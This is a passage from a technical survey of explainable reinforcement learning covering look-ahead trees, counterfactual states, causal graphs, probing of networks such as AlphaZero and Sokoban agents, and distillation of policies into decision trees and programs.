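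*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits the value both by part of the reward and by time. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gets the same split without retraining, by simulating the future from the current state and recording each part of the reward as it arrives. Its agent ran two pumps that feed four connected water tanks. At one point the agent corrected the level in one of the lower tanks first and only later attended to both. An operator who expected it to treat the two tanks equally would have found this odd.

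Users of this system ask questions in ordinary language, and a language model chooses the tool to answer them. GPT-4.1 chose correctly for about 97 percent of 90 test questions. A user can also ask how a different controller would have performed, such as one that simply switches the pumps on and off. The language model then writes that controller as code. Because the code may not match the user's description, a second model checks it before anyone relies on the comparison.

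### Trying out the alternative

With a simulator, we can try both actions and compare what follows, which gives some protection against errors in the learned values. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) does this with a look-ahead tree. Its method, SPOT, samples 100 actions from the policy in the current state, counts how often each occurs, and simulates the result of each different action. It repeats this from every new state, to a depth of three. The branch with the highest counts shows what the agent will most likely do. To show the alternative, SPOT follows the branch that starts with the second most frequent action.

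The system was tested on traffic lights at a simulated crossroads. A stationary car blocked one lane so far back that the queue behind it stayed out of range of the sensors, so the traffic looked normal to the agent. Shapley values for a decision ten seconds later could attribute the decision only to the traffic that the agent saw. The tree for the same decision suggested that a different signal phase would lead to less waiting, so the system advised the human operator to intervene. Fifty decisions later, with the car still there, the system advised the operator to trust the agent.

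Presumably, the tree could reflect the blockage because the simulator contained the stationary car. At a real junction, someone would have to add a car that the sensors had missed to the simulator. SPOT also uses the agent's value estimates in its advice, so errors in those estimates can still affect the advice. It also simulates each action only once at each point in the tree. In the corridor, 95 percent of such trees would show the short route reaching the goal without a fall. Simulating each action many times would fix this, but the trees would take longer to build and read.

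### What would have had to be different

We can also explain an agent's choice with a counterfactual state, a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently. If the corridor robot could sense how slippery the floor was, its operator might learn that it would have taken the long route had the chance of a fall been above 0.1. Ideally, the counterfactual state differs from the actual one by the smallest change that alters the action.

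For small problems, a computer can find exactly the smallest change to a state that would change the agent's action. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) describes each state by a few features. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical features, plus one for every other feature that differs. Starting from the actual state, the algorithm tries all changes of size one and continues outwards from the states where the action stays the same. It only needs to query the policy. It returns the nearest states with a different action and the robustness region, which is the connected set of states around the actual one where the agent acts the same way.

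They applied it to a simulated taxi that has to fetch a passenger and drive to a destination. In a state where the trained taxi picked up the passenger, the region contained three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi by one cell, or the passenger to another stop, changed the action, as it should. In a state where the taxi was still driving towards the passenger, the region contained 125 states. An agent halfway through training drove the wrong way from that state, and its region contained only the state itself.

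In a second grid world, the researchers found a region of two states around a step forward and took it as a sign of a brittle policy, although a region of three states is fine for a pickup. A developer can therefore learn little from the size of a region without knowing what the action is for.

Elashkin and Grumberg point out that the search may also pass through states that the agent can never reach. A developer who is debugging the policy may not mind, since odd inputs are a good way to find faults. But an operator who wants to know what could have gone differently needs a situation that could have occurred. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* requires that, for robots, both the counterfactual state and the counterfactual action be physically possible.

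*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) measures how often four methods explain an agent's decisions using states that are possible. The agent moved bicycles between five stations of a simulated hire scheme, and the paper explains its decisions in 100 states with 38 features each. One method trains a generator to turn a state into a similar one in which the agent would choose a different action. Eighteen percent of the states it generated were impossible, for example because a station held more bicycles than it had room for. The other three methods search through states that the agent could reach by acting differently in the future, or could have reached by acting differently in the recent past. As expected from this kind of search, all of their states were possible.

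The searches were more reliable but slower, taking between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation. The generator took many hours to train but then needed less than a millisecond for each one. None of the methods came close to a minimal change. The generator altered about 26 of the 38 features on average, and even the search that altered the fewest changed about 12, so the operator still has to work out which of them mattered.

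Methods that generate counterfactual images can produce unrealistic scenes. In *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023) tried two earlier methods and got a Pong game in which one player had two paddles, and a motorway scene with cars beside the road. Their own method trains a simpler network to imitate the agent from a list of objects and their positions. It looks for small changes to the list that change the simpler network's action, then checks whether the original agent would also act differently, because the two may disagree in the very cases where a small change affects the decision.

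### Drawing the chain of causes

A causal model connects an action to its purpose through the steps in between. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses graphs whose arrows lead from actions through features of the situation to rewards. An explanation names the feature the action changes directly, the rewards at the end of the chain and the features just before those rewards. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for instance, the agent builds a supply depot because more depots allow a larger army, which can destroy more enemy units and buildings.

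In the original method, experts draw the graph by hand. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) learns it from recordings instead, although experts still choose the variables. For each pair of variables, it fits a statistical model that uses the values of the second variable and all the others to predict how the first will change. It then alters the second variable in the model, holds the others fixed and draws an arrow if at least 97.5 percent of the estimated effects have the same sign.

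Holding the other variables fixed is supposed to rule out coincidences. In a strategy game, both sides build more as time passes, so two unrelated counts can rise together. Zhang and colleagues therefore include elapsed time among the variables. The arrows are trustworthy only if the variables include everything that influences both ends of an arrow, and we cannot prove that they do from the recordings alone.

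As a test, the researchers predicted the agent's action from the variables that the graph marked as its causes. Across four environments, they were right in 86.0 to 91.4 percent of cases, counting only states in which the graph gave the action a cause. Ordinary decision trees, which did not use the graph, scored 80.3 to 94.1 percent and did better on one of the four tasks, pole balancing. Good predictions don't require correct causes, just as a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it.

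A better test is to change something and see whether the predicted effect follows. In one scene from the strategy game MicroRTS, the graph suggested that having more heavy units would leave the enemy with fewer. The researchers simulated the change, and a heavy unit did destroy one of the enemy's, but this is a single case, and a player who knows the rules might have guessed the result. Eight experienced players also predicted what would happen next more accurately with the graphs (8 of 8 answers correct) than without them (4 of 8). This suggests that the graphs are useful, even if some arrows are wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as surrogates for the agent's behaviour and do not claim to recover its internal reasoning.

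### Rules in the user's own words

Explanations can also be general rules. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) use inductive logic programming to search for rules that account for an agent's recorded actions. The user supplies the vocabulary for these rules, a set of simple statements about the environment. For a corridor robot that can see the floor, the method might find the rule "take the short route if the floor is dry".

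The researchers score the rules for each action separately, by how well they match what the agent does. This can show that an agent follows a clear rule for one action but no simple rule for another. They also measure how much each statement contributes and how far two sets of rules differ in form or meaning. A developer can use this measure of difference to compare an agent at two stages of training, since its strategy may have changed even if its return has not. They tried these measures on a road junction, cooperating warehouse robots and a game between opposing agents.

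The rules can only use the words the user supplied. Suppose the robot responds to how bright the floor is, and every dry floor in the recordings was also bright. If the vocabulary includes "dry" but not "bright", the rule about dry floors will fit every recording and seem sensible. To find out whether dryness is the real reason, someone has to test the robot on a dry, dark floor.

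## What can be read from inside the policy network?

A developer can also look inside the corridor robot's network to find out whether the robot responds to dryness or to brightness. Between the camera image and the action, the network computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer. The developer can record all of these and change any of them while the agent runs.

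The most common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from the activations. For a yes-or-no fact such as "the floor is bright", a typical probe computes

p = σ(w · z + b),

where z is the list of activations, w a list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only w and b are trained, while the policy network stays as it is. The probe has to be simple. A powerful classifier might work out the brightness for itself from raw information, and its success would then say little about the network.

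A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Suppose one activation in the robot's network equals the brightness of the floor, and the next layer multiplies it by zero. The probe will be right every time, but the activation will have no effect on the route. The developer can test for this with an intervention, overwriting the activation with its value for a dark floor and watching whether the robot changes its route.

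Trained networks can also represent an environment accurately without acting well in it. In *Interpretable by Design*, Zakershahrak (2025) trained a network only to answer questions about grid worlds. Its maps of the reachable squares had an overlap of 0.99 out of 1 with the true maps, but it earned a return of only 0.31 when it had to act. A network trained only to act earned a return of 0.89, with a map overlap of 0.72.

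### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. It combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates the result, with a search through possible continuations. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in the network. Some were simple, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, and others came from the conventional chess program Stockfish, such as its overall score for a position. For each concept, they trained separate probes on each of the network's 20 layers and at many stages of training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. They also probed the raw board and an untrained network to check that the trained network had added something.

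Many chess concepts could be read from inside AlphaZero's network. A probe on the tenth layer of a well-trained network could account for more than 75 percent of the variance in Stockfish's score. Many concepts became readable around step 32,000 of the million training steps, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing quickly. A few never became readable, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop.

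In all twelve extreme errors where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring formula can ignore such a capture because the engine's search will find it, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently takes it into account. But McGrath and colleagues stress that probing measures correlation. A probe may be detecting some other quantity that usually accompanies the concept, and the network may use neither.

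Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't yet have. They started from pairs of continuations, one that AlphaZero's search preferred and one that it rejected. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of each, they looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

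v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step. They kept a vector only if its example positions helped another program learn, and if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. In one example, most players would continue an attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero withdraws its queen instead, to regroup on the other side of the board.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles built from these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four found its moves more often than before. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary, and with four players it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the concepts rather than from practice. The study suggests that people can learn something from the vectors, but it would take an intervention to show whether AlphaZero's own choices depend on them.

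### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent must dodge enemies and buzzsaws to collect a coin at the end of each randomly generated level. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied an agent that failed about one level in 200. The researchers began with feature visualisation, which shows what a part of a network responds to by producing or collecting inputs that activate it strongly. The usual method starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step. This can produce recognisable objects for image classifiers, but here it gave only featureless clouds of colour. The researchers suspect that the agent recognised objects by small arrangements of pixels, a shortcut that works on real game screens but is unpredictable on other images.

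Collecting real screens worked better. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, they found features that responded to coins, to buzzsaws and to enemies moving left. To check these labels, they edited the weights so that the next layer no longer received a given feature, and ran each version on 10,000 levels.

| Share of levels failed because of | Original agent | Buzzsaw feature removed | Left-moving enemy feature removed |
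|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaws | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemies moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemies moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |

Each edit mostly had the effect expected from its label. The increase in the bottom right corner may be due to enemies that turned round. When the researchers instead left the network alone and made the buzzsaws invisible, the agent failed 32.2 percent of levels because of buzzsaws. Removing the feature had only about two fifths of the effect of hiding the buzzsaws, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

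### Moving the cheese

Finding a coin detector in the network does not show what the agent is trying to reach. Other researchers trained CoinRun agents with the coin always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents tended to run past it to the end. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with a similar fault. The agent was trained to reach a piece of cheese that always lay near the top right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

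The choice of goal was partly predictable from the maze. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split, a formula using three distances, such as the distance from the cheese to the point where the routes split, predicted the choice correctly 82.4 percent of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 percent of the time.

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds to the layout of the maze. The researchers inspected them and picked out eleven that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced these channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze. When the cheese in that maze was in a different place, the agent's most likely action at the point where the routes split changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action still changed in 11 percent, so the channels must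 also carry other information that affects the action.

The researchers could redirect the agent by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and went towards the corresponding spot in the maze. This worked better for some places than others, and worst far from the route to the top right corner. On the direct route to the chosen square, the average probability of each correct step was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all eleven, so the chance of walking the whole route without an error is much lower. Moving the real cheese controlled the agent better than any of the edits, and the researchers conclude that they had not found every part of the network that tracks the cheese.

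### Does a Sokoban agent plan?

The most detailed work of this kind concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, and thinking ahead helps. Some RL agents are built to think ahead by trying out moves in an explicit model of the environment. The agents in these studies are model-free, so they lack such a model. Yet they solve more puzzles if they are made to stand still for a few steps first, as if they used the time to think.

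In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigate whether a model-free agent plans. For them to count it as planning, the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. The agent's network has three layers and runs them three times per move. Each layer has 32 activations for each square of the 8 × 8 board.

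They trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to both. The correct answers are known only once the episode is over. A probe with 160 weights, reading only the activations for the square in question, predicted them far better than a probe that read the board itself. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

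In some episodes, the arrows first showed a short route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the arrows increasingly matched what it later did. A search that improves its plan step by step would behave this way, but the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mainly from selected examples.

To test whether the plans influence behaviour, the researchers designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Rotations and reflections turned these into 200 levels of each type. Left alone, the agent took the short route. The intervention used the probe's own weights. If g is the list of activations for a square and w_k the probe's weights for answer k, the researchers replaced g with

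g + w_k.

This raises the probe's score for answer k by w_k · w_k, so the probe's output must move towards k. The test is informative because the agent's behaviour need not change. The researchers added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

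| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often worked too, presumably because any large disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. Their success varied widely between sets, and the probe vectors did much better, especially in the last layer. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the arrows also changed on unedited squares, forming a new route. Forcing only the next move would not explain this.

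### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had found a similar plan, reaching about 50 moves ahead, in an agent of the same design. They also noticed that the agent sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then tried to explain how the network builds the plan.

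The researchers found they could read the plan without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 directly represent future movement and are called path channels. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel for boxes means that a box on that square will go right. When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, and doing so to 37 random path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent.

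Early layers start the plan by putting activation next to boxes and targets. Small grids of weights, called kernels, then extend this activation square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels for going straight have larger weights than those for turning, so a route tends to continue straight until something stops it. Walls produce negative activation, which the same kernels carry back along the route, erasing its last few steps so that an alternative can take over. If two routes for a box compete, each suppresses the other, and the slightly stronger one soon wins.

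The researchers tested parts of this account by changing the weights. In a level with two equally good routes, they cut the connections that let the "down" and "right" channels suppress each other, and both routes stayed active. When they multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level.

The mechanism also explains why the agent prefers short routes. Long routes do not have weaker activation, even though each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent usually takes the shorter route because its two ends meet sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. An observer who inferred from the agent's behaviour that it weighs the penalty for each step would predict most of its choices correctly but be wrong about how it makes them.

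Taufeeque and colleagues describe the representation that earlier probes found as "predictive, not causal", because the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. Across 10,000 moves, they compared how often editing the channels and using a probe produced a chosen alternative move. For box moves, editing the channels worked in 86.3 percent of cases and using a probe in 82.5 percent. For agent moves, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 percent. The objection therefore matters much more for the agent's route than for the boxes. It doesn't invalidate the successful interventions of Bush and colleagues, since a vector that is only partly right can still push the plan in the intended direction.

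The researchers found many of the same results in four other networks they trained separately. But 21 of the 96 channels remain unexplained, and Taufeeque and colleagues call their account partial. Even a complete account would not guarantee good plans. Bush and colleagues found that plans often contained flaws, such as a missing arrow. A guarantee would require a proof about the network's behaviour on every board, including those where the mechanism fails.

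### Would this work on larger networks?

Sokoban suits this kind of inspection because each channel matches the board square by square, so a researcher can look at it directly. A network that controls a robot arm from joint angles has no such spatial layout. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful explanations of network mechanisms still come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and few have led to concrete improvements in performance.

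Some researchers still expect the methods to scale. McGrath and colleagues argue that AlphaZero was a hard test, since it plays better than any human and was trained without human games. If its network contains concepts that people understand, other capable networks probably do too. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that an explanation based on weights applies to every input, whereas many explanations of larger networks hold only for the input they were tested on.

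Hilton and colleagues suggest that networks may become easier to read as their tasks become more varied. A network can memorise a few levels, but to handle many it has to learn general features, such as what a buzzsaw looks like. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 CoinRun levels, and two of the researchers judged how many features made sense. On average, 20 percent did with 100 levels and 84 percent with 100,000. The judging was not fully blind, because the judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and the researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

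They also want explanations to cover every essential feature of a network, but concede that this may be impossible at scale. Full coverage was already difficult in CoinRun, where even after repeated edits they could not make the agent more than about half blind to buzzsaws without damaging its other abilities.

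## Can the network be replaced by a policy people can read?

Developers who can't fully explain a network may prefer to replace it with a second policy, trained in a form that people can read. The most common form is a decision tree. Each inner node tests a feature of the state, such as whether the chance of a fall is above 0.1, and the result determines which branch to follow. Every path ends in a leaf that names an action. If the corridor robot could sense how slippery the floor was, a tree with this one test and two leaves would contain its whole policy.

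Decision trees are hard to train by reinforcement learning. Deep RL algorithms improve a network through many tiny changes to its weights, but a tree tests either one feature or another, with nothing in between. Most researchers therefore train a network first (the expert) and then distil it into a simpler policy (the student).

### Why copies drift

The simplest way to make a copy is to record the expert and train the student to predict its action in each recorded state. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why this often fails. A mistake can take the student to a state that the expert never visited, for which it has no training data. Suppose the student picks the wrong action in 1 percent of the states that the expert visits, and an episode lasts 100 steps. If mistakes did not affect later steps,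 it would make about one per episode. If it instead goes wrong at every step after its first mistake, it makes about 37 on average. In general, with an error rate of ε and T steps, the loss in performance relative to the expert can grow with T²ε rather than Tε.

More recordings of the expert may not help. The researchers trained a controller to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. Extra laps by the human expert brought no improvement because they were all very similar and never showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the student often got stuck right in front of one.

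Their solution, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects data from the states the student visits. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the student learns from the recording. Then the student acts, and the expert gives the action it would have taken in each state the student visited. The student trains again on all the data so far, and the process repeats. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

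With DAgger, the student's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate of the best available student on the collected states and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly, u is small and the shortfall grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the earlier one. DAgger also needs an expert that can give the right action for any state. Answering these queries is a lot of work for a person, but a trained network can do it immediately, so DAgger suits distillation well.

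### Mistakes that cost more

In its basic form, DAgger counts all wrong actions equally. A tree may then spend many of its nodes on states where the choice hardly matters. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, addressed this with an algorithm called VIPER, which gives each state the weight

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the expert's expected return from state s. The weight is the cost of the worst possible action. If the expert always takes the action with the highest value, this is the same gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips.

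VIPER works as follows:

1. Run the current policy for several episodes, starting with the expert itself.
2. Label every visited state with the expert's action and add it to the data.
3. Draw a sample from all the data so far, picking states in proportion to their weight.
4. Train a tree on the sample with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one test at a time.
5. Repeat, and keep the tree that does best in validation.

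Some networks output only the probability of each action. VIPER then uses the logarithm of that probability as the action value.

Fidelity, the share of states in which a copy agrees with the original policy, can be a poor guide to how well the copy performs. Bastani and colleagues give the example of a row of states in which the largest reward lies below a state near the left end and a slightly smaller one lies at the right end. The original policy goes left and then steps down. A copy that always goes left differs from the original only where it should step down, but it earns nothing. A copy that always goes right differs almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward.

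They prove that weighting by cost removes the factor u from DAgger's guarantee. The proof doesn't cover trees, though, because it needs a student whose training problem is convex. For trees, VIPER is a heuristic that has to show its worth in experiments:

| Task | Nodes in VIPER's tree | Return of tree | Return of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
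| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three returns are the highest possible. Instead of the screen, the tree for Atari Pong received seven numbers describing the ball and paddle. Plain DAgger needed a tree with 7,967 nodes to achieve the same result.

These trees were meant for a computer to check, and people would struggle to read one with 769 nodes, let alone 9,757. In the simplified Pong, a solver searched for a way the tree could lose. It found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers examined this case and found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action. They added one node to correct it, and the solver then proved that the tree never loses. The original network did not fail in this case, so copying the network into a tree had introduced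 the fault.

### Short programs and slanted tests

A policy can also be a short program. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) start from a "sketch", written by a person, that limits the program's structure. The algorithm then tries programs similar to its current one, tunes their numerical parameters, and keeps the one whose outputs are closest to those of a trained network. As in DAgger, the algorithm regularly runs the current program and adds the situations the program encounters to the comparison. The search stops when the return no longer improves.

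For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed programs that switch between PID controllers. This standard type of controller reacts to the present error, the accumulated error and the rate of change. The program found for acceleration computes

3.97(g − r) + 0.01 Σ(g − r) + 48.79(r′ − r),

where r is the engine speed, r′ is the previous reading, g is the target speed, and the sum covers the last five readings. The target is 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. A reader can see at once that the program aims for a higher engine speed in the middle, and that it uses only two of the 29 sensors.

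These programs scored lower than the networks, but they could complete a lap. They also drove more smoothly, coped with more noise and did better on unfamiliar tracks. Verma and colleagues suggest that the sketch kept the policy from fitting the quirks of one track. The sketch also required a person to know in advance that PID controllers would suit the task.

Decision trees need less of this knowledge, but each test in an ordinary tree can only compare one feature with a fixed number. In Pong, a player mainly needs to know whether the ball is above or below the paddle. Since both move, an ordinary tree has to approximate the diagonal boundary between these cases with many tests on the individual heights. An oblique tree can test the difference between the two heights directly. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues,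 2024) uses oblique trees in a method called INTERPRETER, which allows tests on the difference between any two features and converts the finished tree into a Python program.

With 64 nodes, the programs did at least as well as the networks in six of eight Atari games, whereas ordinary trees did not come close even with many nodes. The method failed on two simulated walking robots and could not match the network at Tennis. In the original Atari Pong, trees made with VIPER's weighting did no better than trees of the same size made with plain DAgger, which casts some doubt on the weighting. Kohler and colleagues say the cause may be inaccurate action values, the oblique tests, or their choice to limit the number of leaves and not the depth.

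### A Pong player that watches its opponent

INTERPRETER's Pong program was short enough for readers to notice that one of its six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle where one would expect the height of the ball. This works as long as the opponent follows the ball closely, but the program did worse in a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. After Kohler and colleagues replaced the opponent's height with the ball's in that test, the program played the original game as well as before and no longer did worse in the modified one.

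A saliency map might have marked the opponent's paddle too, but the program also shows which test uses it and what to change, although correcting the program does not correct the network. It is less clear whether the fault came from the network or from training the tree. In ordinary play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are 99.9 percent correlated, so a tree trained on recordings gives little evidence of which one the network followed. Many other policies also fail in the modified game, so the network plausibly had the same fault, but confirming this would require testing the network itself.

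A second edit dealt with a fault in the reward. In Seaquest, the submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the agent was rewarded for destroying enemies and not for bringing divers to the surface. The researchers added a line that makes the submarine surface once it has picked up a diver. The share of games in which it rescued at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 percent.

### Training the tree itself

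Copying the network into a tree can lose information, and training the tree by RL from the start would be simpler. One approach uses soft decision trees, which send each state down both branches of a node with weights between 0 and 1. Small changes to a soft tree have small effects, so ordinary RL algorithms can train it. But its nodes usually mix many features, and converting it into an ordinary tree can greatly lower its return, as Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) found in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*.

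Their method, SYMPOL, trains an ordinary tree throughout. For each node, it keeps a score for every feature, and the node tests only the feature with the highest score. To choose an action, SYMPOL rounds the result of each test to yes or no. To update the tree, it calculates gradients as if this rounding had not happened. The tree can therefore learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm. A neural network estimates the return, but only during training.

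Changing a test near the top of a tree can send many states down different paths. SYMPOL reduces this problem by collecting more experience for each update as training goes on. The finished trees have about 50 nodes on average, and people read the exact policy that RL trained. Marton and colleagues report that the trees do about as well as full networks in most of their environments, and better in those with categorical features, such as types of object. According to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), trees suit such environments because each test separates states by a single feature. SYMPOL trees can still be unsafe, and other researchers have since used counterexamples to repair them.

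### Shrinking the tree or dividing the map

A large tree may contain many branches that contribute little. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distil networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves and then prune them. Their most successful method counts how often the agent visits each node, removes the least visited ones and runs the policy again. If the return has fallen too far, it undoes the cut and tries removing half as many nodes. This keeps nodes that the agent rarely visits but needs for a good return.

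In a lunar landing game, the tree scored 237 with 1,024 leaves, 138 with 116 leaves and 206 with 32 leaves. Some of this variation is probably chance, since the reported spread of the scores is around 100 points or more. Because the method checks only the average return, it could remove a branch that prevents a rare accident.

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) uses regions instead of branches. The method places centre points in the state space and assigns each state to its nearest centre, which gives a pattern of cells called a Voronoi diagram. Within each cell, a linear formula computes the action. The algorithm starts with one cell and trains its formula to copy the network. It then adds new centres at states that are far from the existing centre and where the formula's action scores poorly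 on the network's own value estimate.

One of their policies has just three cells. It drives a car that is too weak to climb a hill directly and has to swing back and forth to gain speed. In the middle cell, the force is

−1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567,

where x is the position and v the speed. At x = −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, a stationary car gets a force of −0.64, which pushes it left. If it is already moving right at 0.03, the force is +0.55. The formula therefore mostly pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, except that it starts it off to the left. In the right-hand cell, the force is always 1, full speed towards the top.

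| Task | Return of network | Return of copy | Number of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 |
| Car on a hill | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 |
| Lunar landing | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 |
| Two-legged walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 |

These are averages over 20 runs. Placing the centres at random gave similar returns on the first three tasks but needed about two to three times as many cells, so the value estimates mainly helped keep the policy small. They may also lead the algorithm to add unneeded cells, because it looks for states with a low value, and a state may be bad whatever the agent does. VIPER avoids this by using the difference between two values.

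The individual formulas are easy to read, but Deproost and colleagues concede that the boundaries between cells may be too complex to give any insight. Which cell a state of the walker belongs to depends on its distance from the centres in 24 dimensions, and no single feature explains the assignment.

### Forty thousand copies

Researchers need a way to compare how readable these different forms of policy are. Studies with people are expensive, and counting nodes works only for trees. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses two measurements that don't require human participants. The time a computer takes to choose an action stands in for the effort a person would need to work out a single decision, and the policy's size in bytes stands in for the effort of reading all of it.

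These measurements are fair only if all policies are written in the same language. A library can evaluate a large network with a few fast matrix operations, so the measurements would miss most of the computation. The researchers therefore "unfold" every policy into plain Python that performs one operation at a time. For example, an unfolded linear policy for the car on the hill computes three weighted sums of position and speed and picks the action with the largest sum. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same score even when their sizes differed greatly.

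Researchers distilled existing expert networks into roughly 40,000 policies: about 35,000 for classic control tasks such as pole balancing, 5,000 for the simulated robots of MuJoCo and 400 for Atari games described by lists of objects. The distilled policies were linear formulas, ordinary and oblique decision trees of 4 to 128 nodes, and small networks. DAgger produced better copies than simple imitation. The copies almost always matched the experts on classic control, but on MuJoCo and Atari even the best distillation methods fell short of the experts on average.

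No type of policy was best on every task. Small networks tended to score highest on classic control, and trees on Atari. The best combination of readability and return came from a small network in lunar landing and from a tree in Pong. The number of features in the state mattered most in predicting how fast a good policy would be. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 features, but none of the copies solved Seaquest, which has 180. The copies were all small, so a larger tree might still succeed, though it would be harder to read.

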